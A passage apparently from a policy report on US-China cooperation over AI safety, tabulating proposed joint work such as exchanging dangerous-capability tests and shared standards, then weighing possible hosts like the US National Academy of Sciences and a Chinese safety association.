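| Exchange tests for dangerous abilities (Sheehan) | The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and member institutes of the Chinese safety association | Some tests would reveal how to build the ability |
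| Prevent misuse by criminals and terrorists (Xiao) | Police, cybersecurity and health agencies, with scientists drafting technical lists | Each government suspects the other's software and intentions |
| Compare malfunctions and safety practices (Xiao) | A joint working group that includes company researchers | Commercial secrecy |
| Study effects on children and work (Xiao) | National academies and universities | It would do little about the most dangerous models |
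| Put shared definitions into standards (Li) | NIST and TC260 | Neither has to adopt the other's wording |
| Develop verification methods (Fujimoto and Benz) | National laboratories and universities | Security rules limit contact between government laboratories |

The US National Academy of Sciences would be well suited to host some of this work. Its arms control committee began meeting Chinese weapons scientists in 1988, and its members can disagree with the government. But few of the people who train the largest models belong to it, so it would need companies to let their researchers take part and speak. The academy could agree with each company in advance on what its researchers may disclose.

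The Chinese safety association has suitable experts but little authority over the companies. CAST could pay for scientists to travel and assure them that attending would not damage their careers, using much the same powers it used against NeurIPS. Xiao suggests meeting online or in third countries. That would solve some visa problems, but an American host would still have to check whether anyone on the guest list worked for an SDN.
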